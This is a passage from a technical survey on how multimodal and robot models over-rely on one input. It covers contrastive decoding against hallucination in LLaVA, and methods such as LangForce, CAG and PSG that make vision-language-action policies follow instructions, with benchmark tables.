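*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared slightly before the criticism by Yin and colleagues, replaces the noise with something closer to the model's actual mistakes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small layer called the *projection* converts image features into inputs for the language model. The method trains a copy of this layer on hallucinated answers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Passing a picture through the copy gives a *negative image*, an internal representation that makes typical hallucinations more likely. The VCD formula then subtracts the scores produced with the negative image.

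In causal terms, this supplies part of what VCD lacks, because the second run is trained to represent the bias, much as CF-VQA's question branch is. But it loses the main advantage of contrastive decoding, since it needs training and a dataset of hallucinated answers.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SEED-Bench (general) | MM-Vet (open-ended) | HallusionBench (visual contradictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 58.6 | 23.7 | 39.2 |
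| Noised picture (VCD) | 57.0 | 24.4 | 39.0 |
| A different picture | 57.4 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Learned negative image | 58.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 |

The learned image did best on MM-Vet and HallusionBench and kept the model's general ability. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because training the ordinary projection on correct answers raised MM-Vet only to 24.3. The gain also depends on the training data, since the learned image scored 29.4 on MM-Vet with a dataset named BPO and 25.1 to 26.1 with three others. On MMHal, which measures hallucination in open-ended answers, the hallucination rate fell from 70% to 66% with BPO and stayed between 69% and 72% with the other datasets.

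With the learned negative image, accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions was 83.7%, against 83.5% for the unmodified model and 80.9% for VCD. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the share of "Yes" answers rose from about 43% to 45%, compared with 52% for VCD, so the learned image causes much less of the shift toward "Yes" that Yin and colleagues criticise. The study does not include their sham methods or the constant and random-number controls, which would show whether the content of the negative image matters.

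### Text dominance in current models

Yin et al. and Bendre et al. both worked with open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their results show that noised images are a poor way to correct those models, but do not establish how strongly the frontier systems of 2026 rely on text.

The closest evidence comes from the 2026 test of corrupted inputs by Kang and colleagues. Text was the dominant input for most of the models, but removing the picture also lowered accuracy. The questions required text, picture and sound together, so the test can't show how often a model answers from the text when the text alone makes a wrong answer seem likely. Testing that requires running current models with greedy decoding on pictures that contradict the expected answer, such as the black banana.

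## Robot policies that ignore an input

In robot control, images often dominate text, the reverse of what usually happens in multimodal language models. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns movements for a robot. According to *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), recent VLAs such as π0.5 and GR00T N1 join a pretrained vision-language model to a second network that generates the movements. In π0.5, this second network, the *action expert*, produces a short sequence of movements at a time. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, each along a predicted direction called the *velocity*.

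### One usual task per scene

People usually collect robot demonstrations by repeating one task in a fixed scene, so a policy that sees a cabinet can guess that the instruction is to open it. *APT* (2026) expresses the consequence as a bound. If v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

0 ≤ H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The middle part is the most that reading the instruction can lower the training loss, and it can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has seen the scene. If 95% of a scene's demonstrations share one instruction and 5% have another, that uncertainty is 0.29 bits. With two equally common instructions it would be 1 bit.

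The bound shows that the instruction can add little, but not that training will produce a policy that uses only the image. To argue that it will, *APT* relies on the image-only policy being simpler. *LA4VLA* (2026) gives another reason. One demonstration can supply thousands of image-action pairs but usually has only one instruction, so the policy gets far more training in linking images to actions than in linking instructions to actions.

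*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well a robot policy can perform from the image alone by training one policy with instructions and another without them. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the average success rate was 47.8% with instructions and 44.6% without. With 50 trials per task, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The policy without instructions did better on 10 of the 24 tasks.

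Like any single-modality baseline, this doesn't show that the full policy uses the shortcut. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested for that in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instruction from policies trained with it. Both groups used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks.

| Success with instructions → without (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
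| Lian and colleagues, separate policy trained without instructions | 97.8 → 90.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 92.0 → 86.0 | 97.4 → 9.8 |
| Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.9 → 10.0 |
| Fang and colleagues, π0.5, instruction removed | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 |
| Fang and colleagues, π0, instruction removed | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 95.8 → 3.4 |

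The Goal set has ten tasks in the same scene. Without instructions, policies succeed about as often as they would by picking one of the ten at random. With instructions, the same policies succeed on nearly all of the tasks, so they can learn to use the words when training requires it. On the Object set, OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well without the instruction, while π0 loses most of its accuracy, either because it relies on the words or because an empty instruction is unlike its training data.

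### Rewarding what the instruction adds

LangForce changes the training. Lian and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which splits a policy into an image-only part and a correction for the instruction:

π(a|v, ℓ) = p(a|v) · p(ℓ|a, v) / p(ℓ|v)

If the image already reveals the instruction, knowing the action makes the instruction no more predictable. The fraction is then close to 1, and the policy reduces to p(a|v). The logarithm of the fraction is the pointwise mutual information of action and instruction, given the image. LangForce is designed to increase this quantity during training, whereas subtraction methods use a similar one to rank answers.

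To estimate both parts with one network, the method places 64 learned tokens between the vision-language model and the network that generates movements, and passes on only what those tokens hold. The vision-language model reads its input in order, so each token receives information only from earlier ones. If the 64 tokens come after the image but before the instruction, they can hold only visual information. If they come after both, they can hold both. Training minimises

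0.7·L_both + 0.3·L_image − 0.1·R

where L_both and L_image are the errors in the predicted movements for the two orders, and R is the estimated log ratio. The image-only error doesn't update the vision-language model, which might otherwise learn the shortcut from it. At test time only the version with the instruction runs, so the method subtracts nothing and costs no extra time.

| Test | Ordinary training | LangForce |
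|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO, Goal set | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| SimplerEnv, simulated tests after training on real recordings | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Real robot, one of four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Real robot, block of a colour absent from the robot's own demonstrations | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The vegetable test is the most relevant of these because Lian and colleagues collected all the demonstrations, 100 per vegetable, in the same scene. On SimplerEnv, the 64 tokens alone raised success to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from training with two orders.

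It is less clear whether that gain comes from the mechanism in the theory. R is the log-probability of the instruction given the image and the 64 tokens, minus a baseline that training treats as a constant. Lian and colleagues compute R in the order where the tokens have received only the image, so the tokens can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. Taken literally, R trains the model to guess the instruction from the image.

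As a check on this point, Lian and colleagues report that LangForce leaves the model more uncertain about the instruction on the Goal set, at 9.47 nats per token against 8.51 for ordinary training. This doesn't help, because ten equally likely instructions would give only 2.3 nats of uncertainty for a whole sentence, so both figures mainly reflect how badly the models predict text. Another possible explanation for the gain is that the term helps the model keep its language ability. In the examples they show, the model could still hold a coherent conversation after training with LangForce, but not after ordinary training.

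They also recommend collecting more demonstrations in which one scene has several possible tasks, which would eliminate the cause. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) takes a related approach with existing data by removing the visual cues that reveal the task.

### Amplifying the instruction while the robot acts

Fang and colleagues correct a trained policy's movements without changing the policy itself. To test whether policies follow instructions, they built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that pair familiar LIBERO scenes with unusual but feasible instructions. Some tasks involve picking up objects that were only background in training, or that the policy never saw in LIBERO. For each trial, they record whether the robot touched the named object, whether it completed the task, and whether it carried out the scene's original task instead.

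On average, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the original one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the original one in 78.6%. When the researchers removed the original task's object from one set of scenes, average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. This fits the idea that the models tend to move the arm toward the familiar object, though part of the rise may come from having one fewer object to confuse with the right one.

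Their correction, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), runs a second branch that receives no instruction, and combines the two predicted movements:

a_CAG = a_image + ω·(a_full − a_image)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. The usual setting, ω = 1.5, adds half the difference between the branches, as visual contrastive decoding would with α = 0.5.

Because the result is a movement rather than a score, its size matters as well as its direction. Suppose the instruction names a can of Sprite 10 cm to the right, but the usual task in that scene is to pick up a can of Coke 10 cm to the left. The image-only branch moves the hand 10 cm left, and the full policy moves it 2 cm left. With ω = 1.5 the hand moves 2 cm right, with ω = 2.5 it moves 10 cm right and reaches the Sprite, and with ω = 4 it moves 22 cm right, 12 cm past the can. In the experiments, a larger ω also reduced reliance on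 the scene, but too large a value made the robot clumsy.

The second branch can be the same policy with its instruction deleted, or a separate model trained without instructions. The separate model usually worked better.

| LIBERO-CF average (%) | Touched named object | Completed new task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5, instruction deleted in second branch | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
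| π0.5, separate image-only model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate image-only model | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

The last two columns show how much of the old behaviour the guidance replaces. With the separate model, π0.5 completed the original task 24.7 points less often and the new one 8.5 points more often. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task 37.6 points less often but the new one only 1.7 points more often, so the guidance mostly disrupted the original task without getting the model to complete the new one.

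In tests on a real arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative, or none where the test called for unseen objects. They ran ten trials per instruction. CAG with the separate model raised the share of trials in which the robot went for the right object by 9.4 points on average, and the success rate by 17.2 points.

The improvement was uneven. When the instruction was to pick up a mustard bottle, the policy went for the right object in 6 trials without guidance and 10 with it. When three identical cups stood in a row and the instruction named the left one, the unguided policy took the usual middle cup in 8 trials, and the guided policy still took it in 7.

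A few more demonstrations helped about as much as guidance. The table combines four of the alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5, successes of 40 | π0.5 with CAG, successes of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Starting from 8 successes, the policy reached 22 with one additional demonstration and 20 with guidance instead. The two methods also worked together. Guidance requires no new robot data, but computing each sequence of movements takes about 1.7 times as long, and the separate model nearly doubles memory use.

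### An instruction that recalls a place

CAG assumes that the instruction should influence the policy more. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found policies that respond to the instruction but still go to the wrong place.

Researchers changed the LIBERO tasks in two ways and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In the second, they kept the scene the same but requested a different object, which was not where it had been in training.

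| Where the gripper first closed (% of trials) | Object moved: its old place | Object moved: the object itself | New request: place of the scene's usual task | New request: the named object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

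The second change separates the two explanations, which the first could not do because the scene and the instruction both pointed to the old location. The first three models follow the scene, as Fang and colleagues would expect. The three π models follow the instruction, but they go to where the named object stood in training. Zhang and colleagues call this the *instruction shortcut*. LIBERO-CF may have exposed it less because many of its objects were never targets in training, so the policy had not learned a location for them.

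Only π0.5 also seems to locate the moved object. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention between the object's name and each part of the picture. In π0.5, the part showing the moved object received 6.4 times the average, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times in the other four models they measured. They also blocked connections to test whether the model uses the location, since attention alone doesn't establish that.

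In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movements by two paths. The tokens that represent the movements can read the instruction directly. They can also read the image tokens, which mark the named object in the picture after reading the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each path in turn across 200 trials with moved objects, leaving the image and instruction unchanged.

| Blocked path | Gripper closed on the moved object | Task completed |
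|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 8 |

The first column excludes cases where the object had moved to a place used for another object in training, because the arm might go there just by repeating a movement it learned in training. The second column can be larger because some of the excluded cases are completed tasks.

When the object is moved, the path through the image leads the arm to its new location, while the direct path pulls the arm back to the old one. In the original scenes both paths lead to the same spot, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct path blocked. Ordinary training therefore does not favor either path.

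### Separating the two paths

CAG removes the whole instruction, which removes both paths. The difference between the predictions with and without the instruction therefore mixes a helpful effect with a harmful one, and a single weight can't raise one while lowering the other.

Suppose a positive velocity moves the arm toward the moved object and a negative one moves it toward the object's old place. The path through the image contributes 1 and the direct path contributes −5, so the policy moves at −4. Without an instruction, the velocity is 0. CAG with ω = 1.5 adds half of the difference between these two velocities to −4, giving −6, which drives the arm more strongly toward the old place. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with a can of alphabet soup. Without guidance, the arm reached the can in 21 of 50 trials. With guidance, it reached the can in 5, and most of the others ended at the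 object now standing in the can's old place.

Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), measures each effect by blocking one path and recording the change in velocity. The effect through the image, v_g, is the ordinary velocity v minus the velocity when the main camera's image tokens can't read the object names. The direct effect, v_d, is v minus the velocity when the movement tokens can't read the instruction. PSG then uses

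v + a·v_g − b·v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1. In the example this gives −4 + 5 + 5 = 6, towards the moved object. Setting b = 1 removes the direct effect completely, which is the same as blocking that path. The mediator keeps its actual value while v_d is measured, so the subtraction leaves the natural indirect effect, whereas CF-VQA's leaves the total indirect effect.

All the tests were in simulation.

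| Success, with reaches to the right object in brackets (%) | π0.5 | With CAG, instruction deleted | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
| Moved objects, Object set | 16.6 (22.0) | 16.4 (26.6) | 40.8 (52.6) |
| Moved objects, average of three sets | 31.7 (62.6) | 29.6 (61.1) | 44.7 (76.5) |
| LIBERO-CF, average of three sets | 12.3 (17.7) | 17.9 (24.7) | 18.2 (30.9) |

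PSG has a clear advantage when objects move, but on LIBERO-CF, where the familiar scene is the main distraction, the two methods complete about the same share of tasks. Some of the trials used to choose a and b also count towards the results. On Object trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the trials used for that choice, success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%. Both corrections contribute. In a separate run of 200 trials, the policy completed 33 tasks unaided, 52 with only the image path amplified, 58 with only the direct effect removed, and 84 with both.

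Suppressing a direct effect requires a comparison run that differs from the ordinary run only in the direct path. CF-VQA can produce such a run because its question branch has a separate score. In a jointly fused network, deleting an input changes everything that depends on it, so the programmer has to know which internal connections carry the shortcut and block them. CAG uses only the movements the policy outputs, so it works with more kinds of policy.

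Contrasting whole instructions can still work if the model is trained differently. The RSS method trains π0.5 on varied instructions and also guides it away from an image-only prediction. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, RSS reached 78.8% of the moved objects in the Object set, compared with 52.6% for PSG. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the guidance.

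PSG also depends on a useful signal in the path through the image. For four of the ten objects in the Object set, the robot reached the moved object in at most 2% of trials. One was the barbecue sauce, whose name drew no more attention to it than other objects' names did. With π0, which doesn't seem to locate moved objects by name, PSG produced 6 reaches and no completed tasks in 500 trials. For objects in the Goal set that had moved more than 30 cm, PSG raised π0.5's reach rate from 24% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced v_g with a push towards the object's true position, the rate rose to 81%.
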